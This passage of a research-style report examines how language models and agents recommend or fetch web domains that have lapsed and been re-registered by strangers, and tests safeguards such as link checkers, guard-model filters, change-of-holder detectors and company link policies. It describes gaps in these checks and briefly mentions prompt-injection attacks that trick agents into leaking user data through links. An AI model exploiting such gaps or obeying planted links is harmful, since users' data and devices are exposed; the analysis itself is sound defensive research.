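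That last figure is much less reassuring than it looks. Muzammil and colleagues label only 5,330 of the 43,100 domains as malicious and 37,700 as benign, so being in the data did not mean that Infoblox had flagged the domain. The paper is inconsistent here, because it also describes the data as domains that the company had already classified as malicious. A better measure is the share of harmful domains that Infoblox had already identified:

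5,330 ÷ 9,171 ≈ 58 per cent.

The other 42 per cent were discovered only when the researchers' own system examined them. Infoblox's data serve large organisations, so the 58 per cent figure is weak evidence of how well the lists in ordinary browsers work.

Unit 42's claim also needs a qualification, because a filter can treat newness as a warning sign. Unit 42 found that blocking new domains for a month would stop 85 per cent of traffic to phishing sites advertised by text message, according to the security news site GBHackers (2025). A filter that uses the creation date would treat a re-registered domain as new, but one that uses a database of past behaviour would treat it as old. Both would treat a domain as old if a registrar had auctioned it without deleting it.

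Some lapsed domains, such as those the scavenger groups buy, already have a bad reputation, and a blocklist may still include them when someone re-registers them. This is probably uncommon, since fewer than 3 per cent of the re-registered domains that Miramirkhani and colleagues followed up had a malicious record.

All three positions could be right about different domains and different filters. But Infoblox's warning is an expert's judgement without a measured rate, and Muzammil and colleagues do not report when the 5,330 verdicts were made. Researchers could settle much of the disagreement by checking whether each domain is on a blocklist just before its release, on the day it is re-registered, and after harmful content appears. Verdicts from before re-registration would suggest that the domain inherited a bad reputation, while later ones would suggest that the filter detected the new holder's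 site. Researchers could also compare re-registered domains with brand-new ones that carry similar content. If blocklists took longer to add the re-registered domains, that would support Infoblox's warning.

### Browsers and agents

A person who clicks a link in a chatbot's answer usually opens it in a browser with Safe Browsing or SmartScreen switched on. If the site is on the service's blocklist, the browser shows a warning before the page loads. The protection is incomplete, but the user gets it without doing anything.

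Agents often fetch pages without a browser, and then they check a blocklist only if the developer has added that step. Unit 42 points out that agents request addresses that the models themselves have written, often with no independent check. If an agent doesn't use a blocklist, it makes no difference how quickly a harmful domain is listed, because the agent will still load a site that every browser has blocked for a year. The same applies to model-written code that loads files from a lapsed domain.

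Agents that control a full browser may be better protected. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, like *ReDence*, tested the tools with automated browsers, and those browsers received the warnings. Neither study tested an agent, though, and an agent's developer could switch the protection off or the agent could click past the warning.

A company's network can also block lookups of listed domains from any program. That covers an agent running on an employee's computer, but not one that runs on its provider's servers and fetches pages from there.

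## Tests of possible safeguards

A blocklist works only after someone has reported a harmful site. Other safeguards act earlier, when a model writes an address or when an agent is about to open it. To stop a visit to a re-registered domain, a safeguard has to detect either that the holder has changed or that the new page is harmful. Most published tests measured something else, such as whether a package exists or a link opens.

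### Asking the model to check its answer

The cheapest safeguard is an extra instruction. Li and Gao tried two of them on GPT-4o-mini with 20,721 coding questions. One told the model not to recommend addresses or packages that could not be reached, and the other told it to avoid recommending any addresses or packages. They also tested a longer procedure, Chain-of-Confirmation:

1. The model lists the packages in the code it has just written.
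2. For each package, it answers yes or no to the question of whether the package exists.
3. It writes the code again, using only the packages it has confirmed.

The procedure relies on earlier research in which models stated facts more accurately when they answered a separate question. The last column below is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Method | Packages in the code | Invented | Share invented | Real packages |
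|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 1,925 | 146 | 7.48% | 1,779 |
| Instruction not to recommend unreachable ones | 1,398 | 90 | 6.43% | 1,308 |
| Instruction to avoid recommending any | 809 | 46 | 5.68% | 763 |
| Chain-of-Confirmation | 1,569 | 57 | 3.63% | 1,512 |

The counts in the first row give 7.58 per cent, so the published 7.48 is probably a mistake. Chain-of-Confirmation cut the share of invented packages by about half, but the new code also contained 267 fewer real packages, three for every invented one removed. This may not matter if the code works without them, but Li and Gao did not report whether the code ran. The procedure also needs several more calls to the model for each answer, which raises the cost for whoever pays for the model.

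Chain-of-Confirmation would not detect a re-registered domain. The model answers the yes-or-no question from its weights, which contain no record of a change of holder after the training cutoff. The correct answer would still be "yes", because the domain exists. Li and Gao tested the method only on packages. It probably works best on names the model has rarely or never seen, whereas a model would readily confirm a lapsed domain that hundreds of old pages recommend.

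*Scam2Prompt* reports that, in tests involving scam addresses, neither splitting the task into steps nor including worked examples in the prompt reduced the rate of malicious code.

### Checking that a link opens

A program can check an address against the live web, which a model cannot do from memory. Rao and colleagues had three models correct their own citations with the team's link checker, urlhealth. It requests each address and classifies it as live, dead with an archived copy, probably invented, or unknown. The models answered 435 questions from ExpertQA and could check and replace links over several rounds.

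| Model | Dead links without the tool | Dead links with the tool | Links that opened, with the tool | Unknown, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 78.0% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 88.9% | About 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 79.3% | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, but the figures for GPT-5.1 are inconsistent. Rao and colleagues report that 0.6 per cent of its final links were dead and 1.8 per cent were probably invented, but they define invented links as a subset of dead ones. Subtracting the live and unknown links from the total gives a dead-link rate of 2.3 per cent, which is about a seventh of the original rate but above the 1 per cent ceiling that the paper gives for all three models.

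Some of the unknown links are dead too. The researchers opened 600 of them in a real browser and found that 89 per cent worked or blocked only automated visitors. If the other 11 per cent were dead and that share applies to each model, about 2 per cent of the final links from GPT-5.1 and Claude were dead but not counted as dead.

The tool also needs a capable model. In a preliminary test with the smaller GPT-5-nano, 7.5 per cent of the final links did not work. The model called the checker but then proposed the rejected addresses again, and 48 invented links remained after up to 14 rounds of correction.

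urlhealth shares the blind spot of the audits. It labels a lapsed domain "unknown" while nobody holds it and "live" once a new holder puts up a page at the old address. The second label may do some harm, because the model and the user have a new reason to trust the link.

Li and Gao propose a broader check, an audit program that could run as a browser plugin between the model and the developer. It would look up the packages, domains and accounts in the generated code and warn about problems. It would flag a lapsed domain that anyone could buy, which urlhealth does not do reliably. But the warning would stop as soon as someone bought the domain, which is when the danger begins. Li and Gao did not test the plugin with developers.

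### Filtering the answer

Many AI services pass a model's output through a guard model, a second model that labels text as safe or unsafe. *Scam2Prompt* ran three such filters on the malicious code from its stress test of seven models:

| Filter | Share of malicious programs caught |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, with an Nvidia guard model | 0 to 0.7%, depending on the model that wrote the code |
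| OpenAI's Moderation service | 0 of 3,452 |
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 | 291 of 3,452 (8.43%) |

Guard models look for harmful content, such as threats or instructions for violence. A short script that sends data to a server contains no such content, and whether it is harmful depends on who runs the server. A guard model has no information about who that is unless it learned of the address in training, so it would be no better at spotting a re-registered domain.

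The researchers also built an agent from GPT-4o that could search the web. They told it to check every address in its code and to return only the word "unsafe" if it found a bad one. The share of malicious code fell from 50.04 to 29.41 per cent. The test does not separate the effect of the search from that of the instruction.

Searching the web would probably help an agent less with lapsed domains than with scam sites. Victims and security companies write about scam sites, so a search can turn up warnings. A search for a charity's old domain mostly turns up years of pages that recommend it, and these would reassure the agent until someone exposed the new holder.

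*Scam2Prompt* argues that AI services should check the addresses in a model's code against outside detection services before showing the code to the user. This check would have removed all the malicious programs in the audit, but only because the researchers used such detectors to decide which programs were malicious. The audit therefore can't show how many harmful addresses the check would miss. A re-registered domain would pass the check until a detection service listed it, which the slow traffic from model answers may delay.

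Audits of model output can also improve blocklists. The researchers reported scam sites whose addresses appeared in the models' output but were missing from the blocklist of MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet maker. Of these sites, 62 have since been added to the list.

The paper also suggests, but does not test, machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer reproduces particular content. To use it against lapsed domains, a developer would need a current list of them and would have to repeat the process as more lapsed. Using the same list as a filter would be simpler.

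### Detecting a change of holder

Lever and colleagues designed a detector called Alembic to find changes of holder from DNS records alone. They reasoned that a buyer can get a domain but can't easily get the servers and settings that the old holder used. For a given date, Alembic takes seven days of records from before it and seven from after, and adds up three scores:

score = change in server addresses + change in number of lookups + change in administrative details

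Each part runs from 0 to 1. The part for server addresses is the share of addresses that appear in only one of the two periods. The part for lookups comes from a statistical test of whether their number changed. The part for administrative details is split equally between the domain's main name server and its administrator's email address, both of which are in the DNS. The dates with the highest totals are the most likely dates of a change.

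The made-up figures below show how the score works and where it can go wrong.

| Part of the score | A stranger re-registers the domain | A charity moves its site to a new hosting company |
|---|---|---|
| Server addresses | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Number of lookups | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Name server and email address | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Total (maximum 3) | 2.99 | 2.00 |

The charity still holds its domain, but its score is fairly high. Alembic ranks dates and does not give a yes or no, so anyone using it to block addresses would have to choose a threshold. The paper does not measure how many honest sites would score above a given threshold.

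Lever and colleagues compared Alembic's scores for 11,564 domains with 17,838 changes of holder recorded in an archive of registration data. Only 4,543 of the changes, or 25.5 per cent, fell within a period for which Alembic had enough DNS records, so it could have detected at most that share. Coverage should be better for the domains that matter most here, because a domain that people and software still look up leaves more records.

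The date a domain was registered is a simpler signal. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (Ferdman and Nikiforakis, 2025) describes LiMS, a system that can use this date to protect a website's visitors. The site's owner writes rules for the outside files and links on its pages. A small program in the visitor's browser intercepts each request and checks with the owner's server whether the rules allow it. If an address breaks a rule, LiMS blocks it for every visitor and alerts the owner. One suggested rule blocks any domain registered after a date the owner chooses, unless the owner has made an exception for it.

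The rule targets a kind of attack that has already happened. An analytics service closed in 2014, and someone later re-registered its expired domain and used it to steal card details from customers of more than 40 online shops.

So and colleagues tested LiMS for speed and for how often the date rule would block legitimate links. In simulations on several hundred websites, the system added 250 to 400 milliseconds to a typical first visit and almost nothing to later ones. The researchers then tracked the links on the home pages of 85 sites through about a year of archived copies. Forty-five sites never added a link to a newer domain. Most of the others did so only occasionally, usually for a new service or an event, but one company linked to a domain 14 days after its registration. A strict rule would have blocked that link until the owner made an exception. The researchers did not measure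 how many re-registered domains the rule would catch.

For an address that a model recalls, the natural date to compare is the training cutoff. Everything the model read about the address is older than the cutoff. If the current registration is newer, the site that the training text described belonged to an earlier registration:

creation date later than training cutoff → the domain has probably changed hands

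In the earlier example, a stranger could have registered the .com domain on 20 May 2026, which would then be its creation date. A model with a January 2026 cutoff that gave out the address would trigger the warning for as long as the model stayed in service. A filter that blocks only domains less than a month old would stop blocking this one in June.

The comparison should cause few false alarms, because a domain that has been continuously registered since before the cutoff cannot trigger it. It also flags invented domains that someone registered after the cutoff. But it misses any domain that changed hands before the cutoff, and much of a model's training text may be years older than that. Comparing the creation date with the oldest archived copy of the address would catch some of these cases:

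| What has happened | Creation date | Compared with the cutoff | Compared with the oldest archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain lapsed, re-registered after the cutoff | New | Flagged | Flagged, if archived |
| Domain lapsed, re-registered before the cutoff | Newer than the old pages about it | Missed | Flagged, if archived |
| Registrar auctioned the expired name without deleting it | Original | Missed | Missed |
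| Owner sold the domain | Original | Missed | Missed |
| Someone hacked an honest site | Original | Missed | Missed |
| Former holder re-registered its own lapsed name | New | False alarm | False alarm, if archived |
| Registry publishes no creation date | None | Can't check | Can't check |

The archive comparison would cause more false alarms, especially for home pages. If an honest company bought a lapsed name in 2012 and has used it ever since, an archived home page from 2008 would still set off the warning. Alembic could catch some of the auctions and sales that both date comparisons miss, because a new holder usually changes the servers even when the creation date stays the same.

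Nobody has published a test of any of these methods on addresses from a model's answers. The main practical obstacle used to be access to registration data. In 2016 Lever and colleagues reported that registries often allowed fewer than 1,000 queries a day and that commercial archives were too expensive for most researchers. Muzammil and colleagues now retrieve records for millions of domains a day, so a large AI company could probably afford the check, though a single developer might still struggle to.

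### What AI companies check

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a description of how some of their products check links. They designed these checks mainly to stop attackers from stealing users' data or planting harmful links, and none of the descriptions includes a test on lapsed domains. The last two columns below are therefore inferences from how the checks work.

| Company | What the product checks | Effect on an invented address | Effect on a re-registered domain |
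|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whether an independent web index has seen the exact address | Usually a warning or a refusal | Opens if the index has the old address |
| Anthropic | Whether the address came from the user, a tool or an earlier search | Refusal, unless it also appears in one of those sources | Opens if it came from one of those sources |
| Google | Whether Google Safe Browsing considers the link unsafe | Remains unless Safe Browsing flags it | Remains until Safe Browsing flags it |

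OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a rule that lets an agent automatically open only addresses that a crawler has already found on the public web. The rule guards against an attacker who tricks an agent into opening an address that contains a user's private information, and then reads the information in the server's records. An address that a crawler has already found is unlikely to contain anyone's secrets. For any other address, the agent looks for a different site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI applies the same mechanism to its Atlas browser and to Deep Research, its research agent.

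This rule catches invented addresses but treats lapsed ones as safe. A crawler is unlikely to have seen an invented address, but it has probably seen one that many pages link to, which is the kind that models remember. If a new holder of the domain puts a page at the old address, the agent can open it without asking. OpenAI acknowledges that the check does not guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy.

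Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a documentation page for developers, describes a stricter rule about where an address comes from. Claude can use the tool to open addresses from the user's messages, the results of the developer's own tools, and earlier searches or fetches, but not addresses it has generated itself. This prevents Claude from using the tool to open a lapsed domain directly from memory. But a lapsed domain can still appear in stale search results or in an old project file that the agent reads. The rule also doesn't cover programs that Claude writes for others to run.

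Developers who use Anthropic's tool can limit it to a list of approved domains. Like a model, the list goes out of date when a domain's holder changes, so the developer has to review it. OpenAI gives two other reasons not to rely on lists of trusted sites. Many reputable sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere, and strict lists produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them. People would also learn to click through warnings about a change of holder if many were false alarms.

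According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), the Gemini app and Gemini in Google's office products use Safe Browsing to detect unsafe links and remove them from answers. In one example, Gemini summarises an email thread and shows "suspicious link removed" in place of a link. *Scam2Prompt* reports that its researchers know of no production model whose generated addresses are checked this way. Both accounts may be correct, since Google describes finished products and *Scam2Prompt* tested models that developers can build into their own products.

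### What owners and registries can do

An owner can prevent the problem by keeping the domain. Paying for several years at a time reduces the number of renewal dates that someone can miss. With yearly terms and a renewal rate of 80 per cent, about 36 per cent of domains would lapse between GPT-5's cutoff and its shutdown 26 months later, on the earlier estimate. If all holders paid for five years at a time and their renewal dates were spread evenly, only 26 in 60 domains would come up for renewal in that period. The share that lapsed would be

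26/60 × 20% ≈ 9 per cent.

This assumes that the renewal rate stays the same, which is optimistic because after five years the person who registered the domain may have left and the contact address may no longer work. Longer terms delay many lapses but do not prevent them.

Retired domains need the same care. An organisation that changes its name or closes a project can keep the old domain and redirect visitors to the new site. The streaming group Sable Squirrel paid roughly $2,700 for a typical domain, which would cover about 370 years of fees at $7.29 a year, the average price in the 2019 experiment. Most of the benefit of renewal goes to people who follow old links, so the owner has little financial reason to keep paying. When an organisation closes, nobody pays the fee unless a successor or an archive takes over the domain. Lever and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that buyers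 had re-registered some closed banks' old domains, probably for dishonest purposes.

Lever and colleagues note that the expiry warnings ICANN requires often fail to reach the domain's holder, and the loss of the website then serves as the last warning. Users of GIMP, a free image editor, noticed such an outage in time for the project to recover its domain. Benedictine University in the United States had no outage to alert it when a domain lapsed that belonged to the provider of two of its backup name servers. The university's other name servers kept working, and a search-marketing company bought the domain and sent some of the university's traffic to an advertising site. Owners therefore also need to monitor their suppliers' domains.

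Website developers can protect visitors from altered scripts by putting a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, in the page. The browser then refuses the file if its contents no longer match the hash. This works however the domain changed owners, including through sales and auctions, but it suits only files that never change. In a study that So and colleagues cite, only 3 per cent of scripts had fixed contents. The browser standard for hashes also does not cover ordinary links.

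When a model generates code that loads a file from a web address, it can't reliably recall the file's hash, so the developer has to compute it from the file. If a stranger already holds the domain, the developer will hash the stranger's file, which will then pass the check. Every legitimate update to the file also requires a new hash, and the page may break until someone adds it.

Registrars and registries know when a domain gets a new holder, but they have no standard way of telling users. Services can look for changes themselves, as PyPI does for its users' email domains, but then each one has to repeat the same work. A public notice of every change of holder could include auctions and sales, which do not show up in creation dates. Registrars and registries would pay to produce it, browser makers and AI companies would pay to use it, and honest buyers of old names would face some suspicion.

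A registry could also refuse to release certain names. Lever and colleagues discuss special zones or stricter rules for banks, infrastructure and other critical services, but they don't know who would decide which domains are critical or how existing ones would move. Restricting who may register has not been enough to prevent malicious reuse in .edu, the zone for American universities and colleges. The researchers found more .edu domains put to malicious use after expiry than expected for a zone of that size.

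Lever and colleagues also ask whether anyone should be able to re-register a domain with a malicious past. They took over an expired domain that a Chinese military espionage group had once used and received a connection attempt every three seconds from a government research laboratory in Taiwan. A criminal could have bought the same domain for the usual fee. The researchers expect registries and registrars to resist keeping such domains off the market because they would lose sales.
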